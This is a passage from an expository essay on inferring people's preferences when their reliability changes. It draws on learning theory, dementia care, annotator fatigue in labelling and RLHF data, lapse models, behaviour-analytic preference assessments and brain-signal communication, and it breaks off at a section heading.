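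An observer of the no-regret learner can simply guess that her favourite is whatever she chose last. An observer who acts on these guesses repeats each of her mistakes one step later, so if values lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 more in total than she does. When she faces several kinds of situation, the observer remembers her last choice in each kind.

The observer is only guaranteed to learn her favourite drink. If she takes tea every day from the start, she has no regret whether tea is worth 1 and every other drink 0, or all the drinks are worth the same. Any estimate of her values is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, so the total error can grow in proportion to the number of days. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method avoids this.

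The Boltzmann learner reveals more because she sometimes takes her second and third choices. The observer counts how often she has taken each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula to infer her values. The error comes from chance variation in her choices and from the average error in her own estimates up to that point. Both shrink as the record grows, so the inferred values approach the true ones. The bound on this error is weak if she rarely takes one of the options, because the observer has little evidence about it.

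Watching someone learn can even be more informative than watching an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person choosing between two actions. One produces an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, an expert knows that her choice of action makes no difference, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she prefers. A beginner doesn't know this, so after getting an apple she tends to repeat the action if she prefers apples and switch if she prefers bananas.

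Giles and Chan found the same effect in larger simulations. In one small environment, they chose four reward functions that all produce the same expert behaviour. Watching the expert never helped the observer tell these functions apart, but when β was 5, watching the learner change course eventually let the observer identify the right one. On a five-by-five grid, learners could be more informative than experts when β was 2, but experts were more informative when β was 10.

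These gains depend on the observer knowing that the person is learning. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so an observer that guessed at random would give the true one a probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts by a learner, an observer that assumed she was an expert had barely improved on that. Its inferences were worst for her earliest attempts and improved as her behavior settled, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. An observer that knew she was learning, but was somewhat wrong about how she learned, still did much better than chance.

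### Why the guarantees do not cover decline

These guarantees don't cover declining rationality, because they assume a no-regret learner, whose average loss shrinks to zero over time. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee by 1, and his β falls from 2 to 0.5 and stays there. He now picks coffee 38% of the time, so his average loss never shrinks to zero. Even if his β had stayed at 2, he would not be a no-regret learner, because he would still pick coffee 12% of the time.

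Copying his last choice also becomes less accurate, falling from 88% before the decline to 62% after it. If his β reached zero, his last choice would be no better than a coin toss, and the observer would still rely on it instead of the better choices he made earlier.

He does not fit the model of a Boltzmann learner either. When β falls from 2 to 0.5, his choices change exactly as if β had stayed at 2 and his estimate of the difference between tea and coffee had shrunk from 1 to 0.25. The guarantee requires such estimates to approach the truth, but this one has moved away from it.

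If the observer counts all the person's choices, more data from after the decline makes its estimate worse. Suppose it assumes β = 2 and sees 100 choices from before the decline. On average, it infers the correct difference of 1. After it also sees 100 choices from the later period, the estimate falls to about 0.55, and after 900 such choices it is about 0.31.

One could reverse the advice about rehearsal and give the earliest choices the most weight. That would be sensible if his values had stayed the same, but if he really no longer likes tea, it would favour his old preference. Whether carers should honour the old preference or the new one is a separate question of principle.

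Memory loss also makes changes of course a less reliable guide to a person's values. Someone who has forgotten which action produced the apple can't deliberately repeat or avoid that action. An observer who expects her to learn may conclude that she doesn't mind which fruit she gets.

### Good days and bad days

In some illnesses, reliability falls and then recovers. Delirium, a sudden state of confusion that often accompanies an infection or a change of medicine, can come and go within a day. Similar changes are a defining symptom of dementia with Lewy bodies, the second most common degenerative dementia in older adults. *Changes in gray matter volume and functional connectivity in dementia* reports that 80 to 90% of these patients have marked fluctuations in attention and alertness. An episode can last from seconds to months, even in the same person.

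Matterson, Wilson-Menzfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances*, interviewed seven people caring for a husband or wife with this dementia. One husband could be "alright in the mornings" and confused by the afternoon, much like the man with the tea. Another had about three bad days a week, when he was sleepy and "just can't be bothered with anything". The carers found no reliable trigger. One blamed bad nights, but another said her husband slept well and was worse after overdoing things the day before.

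An observer could misread the husband's "can't be bothered" days. He may have lost interest, or he may find it too much effort to start anything. He may also want a rest, in which case his refusals accurately reflect his preferences.

To tell these apart, a carer needs a measure of alertness that does not depend on what the person chooses. Asking relatives directly whether someone's alertness fluctuates does not reliably distinguish Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's disease, according to *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies*, a consensus report by specialists. Questions about daytime drowsiness, staring into space and disorganised speech work better. The report also recommends repeated computerised attention tests as an independent check. *Covariant perfusion patterns provide clues to the origin of cognitive fluctuations* describes one such measure, how much a person's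 reaction time varies when she has to choose between responses.

The clinical rating scales are less useful for this purpose. *Clinical outcome measures in dementia with Lewy bodies trials* reports that clinicians using one common scale agree almost perfectly about severe fluctuations but only fairly well about whether a patient has any. Another scale covers the previous month, so it may help with a diagnosis, but a carer can't use it to judge whether the next ten minutes are a good time to ask the patient about lunch.

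A carer could give a short attention test before each preference session and compare the person's choices on good and bad days. If the ranking is the same on every good day and the bad-day choices are closer to random, a change in reliability is a better explanation than a change in preferences. If the person reliably chooses something different on bad days, such as a quiet room, then they probably want something different on those days, or something else is consistently influencing the choice.

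Long episodes are harder to recognise because someone two months into a bad spell can seem to have declined permanently. *Covariant perfusion patterns provide clues to the origin of cognitive fluctuations* notes that people with Lewy body dementia can return to near-normal thinking without any obvious change in their surroundings. Carers who have stopped asking the person what she wants may miss her recovery.

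### Fatigue in people who label data

Researchers can measure drift more directly when the questions have known answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, analysed records from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs as showing a cat, a truck, an aeroplane and so on. On average they were right 94.9% of the time. Mou and colleagues compared each person's first 100 answers with their last 100, and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce a fall that large in only one or two of the 2,571 people. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder pictures do not explain the falls.

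Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks meant to catch careless workers. The declines also followed different patterns. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then got much worse. Another dropped briefly to about 15% and recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A model in which β falls steadily would not describe any of these three patterns well.

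Skilled professionals' accuracy can also change within a single morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues then built a system that decides for each case whether to rely on a person or a computer model. It can use the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. With a simulated expert based on the worker who deteriorated sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version that ignored time. Most of that gain came from learning in advance when the expert tended to be less accurate. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. The feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time.

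A carer who asks someone about their preferences cannot check whether the answers are right. She could test the person's reliability by mixing in questions whose answers she knows, but someone who can still recognise a cat may no longer be able to weigh an outing against a nap.

Long runs of the same answer are another sign of fatigue, and they can be detected without knowing the correct answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Two of them gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on, and runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. The study calls this "autopilot".

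A long run of the same choice is ambiguous evidence about preferences, because it can come from someone who chooses reliably or from someone who has stopped thinking about the choice. The woman who takes tea on 88% of mornings has it about eight days in a row on average before she takes coffee. When the figure falls to 62%, her average run of tea is under three days. Her carers can test whether a long run reflects a preference by moving the cups around. If she keeps taking tea wherever it is on the tray, she prefers tea. If she keeps taking whichever cup is on the left, she is probably choosing without thinking.

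Fatigue could also affect AI systems that learn from people's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who compare pairs of AI outputs, and let the value of an output depend on the rater's state s. The data then reflect an average over states:

average P(A over B) = E[σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))].

Here r(A | s) is how much a rater in state s values output A, and E averages over the states people were in when they did the rating. The function σ turns a difference in value into a probability, as in the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The effects of mood and tiredness largely cancel out in a big data set if they vary independently around a stable preference, but not if raters are persistently exhausted or distressed and this pushes their judgments in one direction.

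Suppose alert raters prefer the more careful of two answers 70% of the time and exhausted raters prefer it 20% of the time. If half of the labels come from exhausted raters, the more careful answer is chosen only 45% of the time, and the system learns that people prefer the less careful one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not change this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this effect as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not shown that it happens in practice. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank ordinary answers.

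Some engineers already let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes methods that adjust it for each annotator, for each type of feedback, or according to signs of difficulty such as the time spent. This would help if exhausted raters' choices were closer to 50/50, but it would not correct for raters who prefer the careless answer 80% of the time, because no positive β can reverse a preference.

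### Models that switch between engaged and lapsed

The worker who dropped to 15% and recovered seems to have switched abruptly between two ways of answering. *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) models such switches with two hidden states. In the engaged state the person chooses as usual, for example by the Boltzmann formula, and in the random state they are equally likely to choose any option. The person has some probability of switching states after each choice, so lapses tend to last for several choices.

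The observer never sees the state and has to infer it. Suppose a man takes tea over coffee 88% of the time when engaged, and the observer is 90% sure that he is engaged. He then takes coffee. An engaged man would do this 12% of the time and a lapsed one 50% of the time, so the probability that he is engaged falls to

(0.9 × 0.12) / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.68.

After a second coffee it is 0.34, and after a third 0.11, if we ignore the chance that he changed state along the way. The observer then gives his choices little weight until he seems engaged again.

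A woman who takes her preferred drink 62% of the time may have a constant β of 0.5, or she may have a β of 2 for a third of the time and choose at random for the rest. The model can distinguish these two cases even though the percentage is the same. In the second case, her mistakes come in clusters, and her carers can learn a good deal by asking her when her β is 2.

In simulations, Li and colleagues found that a model with constant noise underestimated people's reliability when they were engaged and overestimated it when they had lapsed. They also refitted four published data sets. Allowing for lapses significantly improved the fit for the group as a whole in two of them, although the improvement was small for most individuals. In two of the data sets, the fitted β rose once the model separated out the lapses, so some of what had looked like generally poor choosing was occasional inattention.

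*HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) applied a similar model to depressed and healthy people judging the length of a cartoon mouth. When engaged, the depressed group was right 80.9% of the time and the healthy group 84.3%. During lapses, the figures were 48.4% and 55.3%, both close to guessing. Because the groups differed even when engaged, lapses do not account for the whole difference between them.

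The main weakness of these models is their assumption about lapses. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026), which models engagement in a depression study, assumes that a lapsed person picks either answer with a probability fixed at 50%. This assumption does not fit a person who stops paying attention and takes whatever is on the left, or one who has changed his mind. If the man has come to prefer coffee, he will take it morning after morning. A model whose only states are "engaged and prefers tea" and "random" will treat his new preference as one long lapse and discard the evidence his carers need.

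Researchers can check whether a supposed lapse is really a change in preference by looking at the choices within it. If a man were choosing at random between coffee and another drink, the chance of his taking coffee 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Adding a third state for "prefers coffee" would let the model consider that his preference had changed. Response times also help to identify lapses. In simulations, *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) recovered the engaged and lapsed states most accurately with a model that combined switching between states with response times.

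### Letting the values change instead

Other researchers hold the planner constant and let the reward function vary. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an existing method for studying animals. This method treats the reward function as a blend of a few "goal maps", each giving the value of every place, and the blend shifts smoothly over time. Its designers suggested that an animal's goals change because of fatigue, satiation and curiosity, and the method predicted animal behaviour very well. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* itself proposes a version in which the animal switches abruptly from one goal to another.

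Satiation is a good reason to let the rat's values change in the model, since a rat that has drunk its fill wants water less. Fatigue could change either the rat's values or its rationality. A tired rat may want to rest, or it may want the same things as before and pursue them badly. Both explanations can predict the same choices, so accurate prediction does not favour either.

Allowing the values to change also gives the observer more to infer from the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ambiguity of the reward function can then arise at every moment, and looks for the explanation with the fewest reward switches. For the man with the tea, this would give one set of values each morning and another each afternoon. That regular pattern would be a clue that something other than his values may be changing, since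 few people lose interest in everything each afternoon and recover it overnight.

A machine that helps someone in real time may have to interpret a change in their behaviour quickly. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for chores such as loading a dishwasher. The person picks up an object, the system decides where to put it, and the person corrects the placement. The system updates its estimate of the person's preference after each correction, on the assumption that people's actions during a task reveal what they currently prefer. In simulations, it adapted well to people whose preferences changed.

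That is the right response when a healthy person has decided to put the blue cups on the bottom shelf. But if someone is becoming confused, the same response replaces what the system learned when she chose well with what she does now. The observer in the tea example made the opposite error by keeping β constant and treating old and new evidence as equally reliable. Here the system favors the newest evidence even if it is the least reliable.

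During a slow decline, an observer who assumes a constant β underrates the options that carers ask about later, relative to earlier ones. Suppose the woman from the start of this section values the radio at 1.0, and said yes to it 88% of the time in spring. In autumn the home starts a music group, which she values at 2.0. Her β has fallen to 0.5, so she says yes to the group only 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a constant β concludes that she likes the group half as much as the radio, when she likes it twice as much.

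Her carers could use her breakfast choices to correct for this. The log-odds of her choosing tea over coffee have fallen to a quarter of what they were. If this is entirely due to β, multiplying the log-odds for the music group by four gives the right answer. But if her preference for tea over coffee has also halved, the log-odds at breakfast will have fallen to an eighth. Her carers would then multiply by eight, which would make the music group seem four times as valuable to her as the radio.

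## How clinicians assess preferences without relying on speech

A carer who wants to know whether a woman now prefers the music group to the radio can offer her both and watch what she does. Behaviour analysts have four standard procedures for this. Each requires different abilities and relies on a different model of how she turns preferences into choices, so she may seem to have firm preferences under one procedure and none under another.

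### Four ways of offering items

In the *single-stimulus* procedure, which Pace and colleagues used in 1985, a carer offers the person one item at a time. If she approaches the item, she gets it for a short time, and then the carer offers the next one. After several rounds, an item's score is the percentage of offers on which she approached it. A common rule counts 80% or more as a preference. In *Single Stimulus Preference Assessments*, Chazin and Ledford (2016) also have the carer time how long a child plays with each toy and record bad reactions when an item first appears, such as screaming or throwing it.

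The person only has to notice one item at a time and respond in a way the carer can recognise. The carer assumes that the person will approach any item she would rather have than nothing. The score doesn't compare the items with each other, so if she approaches every item, they all tie and the carer can't tell which she prefers.

Fisher and colleagues described this problem in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992) and tried a *paired-stimulus* procedure instead. They offered two items at once and gave the person only the one they approached first. They paired each item with every other item and scored it by the percentage of its pairings in which the person chose it. Romani (2025), in *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, used the procedure with Diego, a 14-year-old autistic boy who chose between six activities. He chose online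 videos in all five of their pairings and LEGO in one of its five.

When two items are offered together, the person must see both, compare them, and accept that taking one means losing the other. The carer assumes that she tends to take the one she values more, wherever it is on the table. Fisher and colleagues found that offering items in pairs separated them more clearly than offering them singly, and better predicted which items people would work for. However, six items need 15 pairs and ten need 45, and the repetition can bother someone with a failing memory. Bigwood and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier dementia study: "Why are you asking me again? I thought I just did this."

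Dorothy's procedure, *multiple stimulus without replacement*, is quicker. The person has each item she chooses for about 30 seconds, then the carer removes it from the row and rearranges the rest before she chooses again. An item's score is its average place in the order of choice over several sessions. DeLeon and Iwata (1996), in *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences*, tried this with seven people. It took less than half as long as presenting items in pairs, gave moderately to highly similar rankings, and identified about as many reinforcers (items a person will work for). When they instead put each chosen item back in the row, people never picked some items that they later worked for, presumably because they kept taking their favourites.

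The person has to scan a row and compare up to six items at once. The carer assumes that each pick is the person's favourite of what remains, and that having one item doesn't change how much the person wants the others. The second assumption is doubtful for food, since eating one biscuit makes the next less appealing.

In the *free-operant* procedure, the carer leaves all the items on the table for five or ten minutes and times how long the person handles each one, without asking them to choose. In 1998, behaviour analysts tested a five-minute version with ten people with developmental disabilities. It identified items that worked as reinforcers, and it took less time and provoked less problem behaviour than offering items in pairs. The person needs to be able to reach the items and start using one without help, which rules out some people with apathy.

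The free-operant procedure also assumes that people spend longer with things they value more, which isn't always true. A woman may fall asleep with a magazine on her lap, or she may want a cup of tea all morning and finish it in two minutes. If she spends the whole session with one book, the carer learns nothing about her second choice.

Some people get upset when a carer takes things away. In *The effects of preference assessment type on problem behavior*, Tung, Donaldson and Kahng compared three procedures for people who use problem behaviour to get objects. They saw more of it when objects were presented in pairs or rows than when people had free access to them. But Bigwood and colleagues cite a study in which children who misbehaved to get attention did so during free access, when the adult was paying them less attention. So the procedure likely to cause the least problem behaviour depends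 on what the person is trying to get.

None of the four methods lets carers set out a walk or a conversation on a table, so they sometimes offer pictures or videos instead. The person then has to understand that a picture of a garden stands for going to the garden. Guérin and colleagues recommend checking first that the person can match videos to real objects, and objects to videos, at least 80% of the time.

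### Taking whatever is on the left

A woman who always takes the item on the left can seem to have firm preferences if her carer shows each pair of items in only one arrangement. Suppose the carer presents all 15 pairs of six items, always with the alphabetically earlier item on the left. The book, which comes first alphabetically, wins all five of its pairings. If the carer then repeats every pair with the sides swapped, each item wins exactly half of its pairings across the two rounds, and the woman no longer seems to prefer any of them.

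Many people with such a habit follow it only some of the time. Suppose another woman takes the left-hand item half the time and otherwise chooses by taste. She likes the radio best, then the puzzle, newspaper, drawing, cards and book. The table shows how often she would choose each item on average.

| Item | Always takes the left, sides fixed | Always takes the left, sides swapped | Half habit, half taste, sides fixed | Half habit, half taste, sides swapped |
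|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cards | 80% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Drawing | 60% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Newspaper | 40% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Puzzle | 20% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Radio | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

When each item stays on the same side, the second woman's habit happens to cancel out her taste completely, so she seems to have no preferences. Swapping the sides recovers her true ranking, but the gaps between items appear half as wide as they would without the habit.

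The carer can tell indifference from a habit of choosing one side by also recording which side each choice came from. Over 30 choices, someone who is indifferent takes the left-hand item about 15 times. The first woman takes it 30 times and the second 22 or 23 times. Someone choosing by coin toss would take it at least 22 times in fewer than one in a hundred sets of 30 choices.

Swapping the items' sides reveals the first woman's habit but not what she likes, because her taste never affected her choices. To learn that, her carer has to change the task, perhaps by offering one item at a time.

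Even when a row of items is rearranged after each pick, a habit of choosing by position can look like a preference. In Bigwood and colleagues' sessions, the researchers moved the leftmost remaining item to the right-hand end after each pick. Someone who always took the leftmost item from a row labelled A to F would then choose A, C, E, B, F and D. She would produce the same complete ranking in every session that started with the same row, so a carer needs to shuffle the starting order as well.

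Another way to check that choices reflect preference is to include an option that brings nothing. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, offered two autistic teenage boys photographs of different kinds of attention, such as head rubs, praise and eye contact. One card was blank, and choosing it brought no attention. Neither boy ever chose it, whereas a boy who picked by side would have chosen it about half the times it was offered, if it appeared equally often on each side.

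### Whether the person will work for it

Behaviour analysts check an inferred preference with a *reinforcer test*, in which they see whether the person will do something else to get the chosen item. This is a better check than predicting more behaviour of the same kind, which is how observers usually test an inferred reward function, if they test it at all. If a person takes the left-hand item out of habit, a reward function that records the habit as a preference would still predict their choices, and so would the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

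The tester picks a simple action, such as pressing a button, and counts how often the person does it when it produces nothing. Next, each press gives the person the item being tested for a few seconds. Then the presses stop producing the item. If the person presses more often when the item is available and less often when it isn't, the item is a reinforcer.

People will usually work to get the items that rank highest in a preference assessment. In *Using a choice assessment to predict reinforcer effectiveness* (1996), Piazza and colleagues sorted items into high, middle and low preference, then tested whether people would work for them. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, the high-preference items were effective rewards for all four people, the middle ones for two, and the low ones for none.

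Whether people will work for a low-ranked item depends on what else is available. *Relative Versus Absolute Reinforcement Effects* (1999) tested items that a person always approached when offered alone but chose in at most a quarter of pairs. When people could work for either this item or a favourite, seven out of eight worked for the favourite. But when the less preferred item was the only one on offer, six of those seven worked for it as fast as they had for the favourite. A carer who rules out everything at the bottom of a paired ranking may therefore be excluding things the person enjoys. Newman and colleagues found the same with Marley and Alex, who worked for their less preferred kind of attention once the favourite was no longer available.

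A tester can also measure how much work a person will do for a reward. On a *progressive ratio schedule*, each successive reward requires more work, and the *breakpoint* is the last requirement the person completes. Romani used a version in which 20 seconds with an activity required 1 button press at first, then 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and finally 500. Diego kept pressing for videos until the requirement reached 500, and for LEGO until it reached 50. For two other children, the requirement at which pressing dropped off was five and ten times as high for the favourite as for the least preferred activity. By mistake, Romani tested the favourite first with Diego and last with the other two, but the children worked more for the favourite in either order.

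Requiring more effort for each reward can also reveal a preference that doesn't show when rewards are easy to get. Behaviorist Book Club reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which two people with developmental disabilities could press either of two panels, each for a different reward. When both rewards were foods, a clear preference appeared only after the number of presses required rose from 1 to 5 or 10. At one press each, a person can easily get both. When one reward was a food and the other a leisure item, no clear preference appeared even when up to 20 presses were required, possibly because neither was a good substitute for the other.

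Breakpoints give carers a unit for measuring preferences, which choices between two items cannot. Suppose a woman values music at 3 and a magazine at 1, and the effort of each press offsets 0.03 of that value. If she stops pressing when the effort outweighs the reward, she will make up to 100 presses for music and 33 for the magazine. If illness doubles the effort of each press, the limits fall to 50 and about 17, but the limit for music is still about three times as high. Her carers can therefore compare breakpoints that they measured while she was in the same state. If they measured the music in spring and the magazine in autumn, the difference could reflect a change in her state rather than her preferences.

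The numbers also depend on how the work required for each reward increases. Lambert, Osina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand*, had 96 adults with disabilities roll a die to earn snacks or songs. The work required increased within a session in one version and between sessions in a slower one. Results from the quicker version predicted how much people worked and consumed in the slower one, but not how sensitive they were to increases in the work required. One reason may be that by the time the requirement is high within a session, the person has already eaten a good deal. As Lambert and colleagues point out, a child who would eat only seven sweets if they were free is unlikely to work for an eighth.

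The reinforcer test also assumes a planner that makes people work harder for what they value more. The patients with ventromedial damage who kept choosing the action for a food they had tired of might well pass the test for that food. A woman with apathy might fail it for music she loves because she can't do the pressing. Passing both tests is still better evidence of a preference than passing either alone, since a habit would have to bias choices from a table and button presses in the same direction to produce a false result.

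It is uncertain how well the four procedures predict the test, because most studies involved between four and ten people. The evidence is strongest for the top choices from pairs and rows. Ranking items by the time a person spends with each one alone is less dependable. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of a single stimulus engagement preference assessment* (2001), this ranking closely matched the ranking from pairs for only two of four people.

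### Four people with dementia

Bigwood and colleagues worked with Dorothy, Anna, Nina and an 80-year-old man called Luka. All four spoke in full sentences and could consent to take part. The researchers explained the study in plain language to each person and a supporter they chose, and each person could say in advance whether to continue if they later lost the ability to consent. Carers also described how each person showed distress so that the researchers could stop if they saw the signs, but they never saw any.

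Each person had four sessions of a standard procedure, then six more in random order, two standard and four adapted. Dorothy and Luka chose from a row of six items. Nina saw seven items one at a time, and Anna had free access to seven items for ten minutes.

Luka's carers suspected that he chose things to please people. In the adapted sessions, the researchers told him that the items weren't theirs, so his choices could not offend them, and asked him to explain each choice. His ranking hardly changed, with the newspaper, drawing and word search near the top. If he had been choosing to please people, either the reassurance failed or the choices he made to please them happened to match his own tastes. Bigwood and colleagues suspect that he was choosing what he wanted to talk about, and suggest leaving him alone with an item to see whether he uses it.

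Dorothy's ranking also held up, except for the drawing pad. She made fewer remarks about buying and selling in the adapted sessions. Only Dorothy was told that the items were not for sale, but Anna's remarks about buying or already owning them fell nearly as much in those sessions, from 2 a session to 0.5. Some of Dorothy's improvement may therefore have come from getting used to the sessions.

Anna's results changed the most, because she took up the book she had ignored. She spent an average of 58% of the session with it, but this ranged from 4% to 82%. The adaptation combined two changes, the conversation beforehand and the excuse about paperwork. She may have turned to the book because she had had enough conversation by then, or because the excuse made her give up on getting any more.

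Nina often said she was lonely, with remarks such as "No one here talks to me." In her adapted sessions, the researchers asked why she liked each item she chose, and chatted for a minute whenever she started a conversation. Her time with the book fell from an average of 14% of the session to 5%, while her time with the newspaper and yoga rose slightly. Company seems to have had opposite effects on the two women's book reading. Anna had company before the session and then picked up the book, while Nina could talk to the researchers instead of reading it. A carer who saw only how long each woman spent with the book might conclude that Anna had become interested in books and Nina had lost interest in them.

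The researchers also counted *indices of happiness*, such as smiling and laughing, and indices of unhappiness, such as frowning, crying and walking away. They added indices of confusion, such as a blank stare or "huh?". All four people showed more happiness in the adapted sessions. Anna's rate rose from 0.2 or 0.3 signs a minute to 0.4 or 0.5, about two more signs every ten minutes. Nina's signs of unhappiness fell from 0.2–1 a minute to at most 0.2. Dorothy and Anna showed a little confusion in the standard sessions and none in the adapted ones.

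These counts add to a ranking because they reflect how the person feels as well as what she picks. But three of the four adaptations involved more conversation, and people smile when someone talks to them. Dorothy's results are the easiest to interpret because only the introduction changed. Even then, some of her smiles may have been merely polite, like her offers of tea. Politeness could also have affected the questionnaires, where respondents rated the standard and adapted sessions about equally well.

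The study is much too small to establish how well the adaptations work for people with dementia in general. The researchers chose each adaptation by clinical judgement after seeing that person's standard sessions. They gave Dorothy, Luka and Nina only 30 seconds with each item, which is hardly long enough to find a word in a word search. Longer access can change the results. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* cites a study in which people ranked some leisure items higher when they got them for 15 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

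Bigwood and colleagues also ran no reinforcer test, so nobody knows whether Anna would have made an effort to get the book. All four participants could talk. Bigwood and colleagues justify testing people who can talk by pointing to Dorothy, whose favourite turned out to be a puzzle that neither she nor her carers had named when asked. The procedures might work differently for someone who can't follow the introduction, which was so important here.

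### Whether measured preferences last

A preference ranking is useful only if it still holds when the carer acts on it. Newman and colleagues ran one or two sessions a week and required the same most and least preferred kinds of attention three times in a row. Marley met this criterion in three sessions and Alex in four. In *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses*, four teenagers chose between pictures in three sessions. Two teenagers' choices correlated significantly across all three sessions. For another, only the second and third sessions agreed, and the fourth boy's choices showed no significant agreement.

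Over longer periods, the evidence that preferences stay stable is mixed but fairly encouraging. In *Some determinants of changes in preference over time* (2006), Hanley, Iwata and Roscoe followed the leisure preferences of ten adults with developmental disabilities for three to six months and found them relatively stable in eight. Bigwood and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Mesman and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues, that found stable preferences in people with dementia. That literature is small, and a preference that lasts through one stage of an illness may not last into the next.

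*A comparison of preference‐assessment methods* (2016) studied people with autism or brain injury. Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the paper recommends offering items in pairs or rows for steady rankings, and giving free access to the items for calmer sessions.

A person's ranking can change even when their preferences haven't. Suppose a woman values six items at 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and chooses from a row with a β of 1. She takes her favourite first 63% of the time. In two sessions a month apart, her first picks will differ 54% of the time even if her values stay the same. Averaging several sessions at each date would show whether the difference is more than noise. A carer who runs only one session each time could easily mistake noise for a change in taste.

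People may also choose an item more often after going without it for a while, and less often just after having plenty of it. If a carer tests a man before lunch in March and after lunch in June, he may seem to have lost interest in food. The carer can avoid this by testing him at the same time of day and writing down what he has just had.

### People who cannot reach or point

Someone who cannot reach for an item may still be able to press a switch, such as a large button operated with a hand, a foot or the side of the head. The logic of the reinforcer test is essential here because some presses may be involuntary. For example, a woman whose arm jerks will set off a switch whether she wants anything or not. Her carer can compare how often she presses when the switch plays music with how often she presses when it does nothing. If the two rates are the same, the presses are not evidence that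 she wants music.

Gaze has a similar problem, since people look at things that are bright or strange as well as things they want. *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* describes a test in which Gerard, a teenager who injured himself, could earn rewards by looking. When he got everything without having to look, he looked 0.35 times a minute. The rate rose to 1.20 when looking earned him music and 1.07 when it earned him beads. For one ball it was 0.40, hardly above the initial 0.35.

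Gerard also hurt himself more often when he had to earn the items, at between 1.67 and 10.06 times a minute, compared with 1.15 when everything was free. The researchers moved him to an inflatable chair to try to reduce the self-injury, and continued with only three of the items. People will work for a strong reinforcer, but having to work for it may make them miserable.

A few people cannot make any reliable movement. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients who were either in this condition or gave only faint, inconsistent responses. They asked each patient, lying in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine moving around a familiar place. The two tasks activate different parts of the brain, so the scanner can show which one a person is doing. Five patients produced the right patterns on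 request.

One of the five patients then answered yes-or-no questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, by imagining tennis or navigation. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and his answer to the sixth could not be read from the scan. Guessing would produce five correct answers about once in 32 attempts. Nobody had been able to communicate with him at the bedside.

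Bodien and colleagues tested many more patients in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), using brain scanners, scalp electrodes, or both. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 showed brain activity in response to them. But only 43 of the 112 patients who did respond at the bedside passed the brain test. Because the test missed most of the patients known to follow commands, failing it doesn't show that a silent patient has no wishes to express.

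One man has communicated his preferences through brain signals, though his ability to think was not in doubt. Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) implanted electrodes in his brain after motor neurone disease had left him unable to move even his eyes reliably. He learned to answer yes or no by raising or lowering the pitch of a tone, and used this to pick letters at about one a minute. He asked for particular soups and for an album by the rock band Tool, played loud.

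If a patient's thinking may be impaired, a carer would need to check that her answers are reliable as well as that the equipment works. Asking "do you want the radio on?" and later "do you want it off?" works like swapping sides, because it catches a patient who says yes to everything. It would miss a patient who reverses yes and no, but questions with known answers, like the one about Alexander, would catch that. Neither check shows that the patient can weigh the radio against an hour of quiet.

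## When someone else expresses or predicts the preference

When carers can't get a reliable answer from a patient, they often turn to someone who offers to help her answer, or who knows her well enough to answer for her. The record then depends on two planners. The patient's planner turns her values into behaviour, and the helper's turns that behaviour, along with what the helper knows and wants, into a typed sentence or a tick on a form. If the helper's answers don't depend on the patient at all, an observer will learn as little about her as from the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

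### Who chooses the letters

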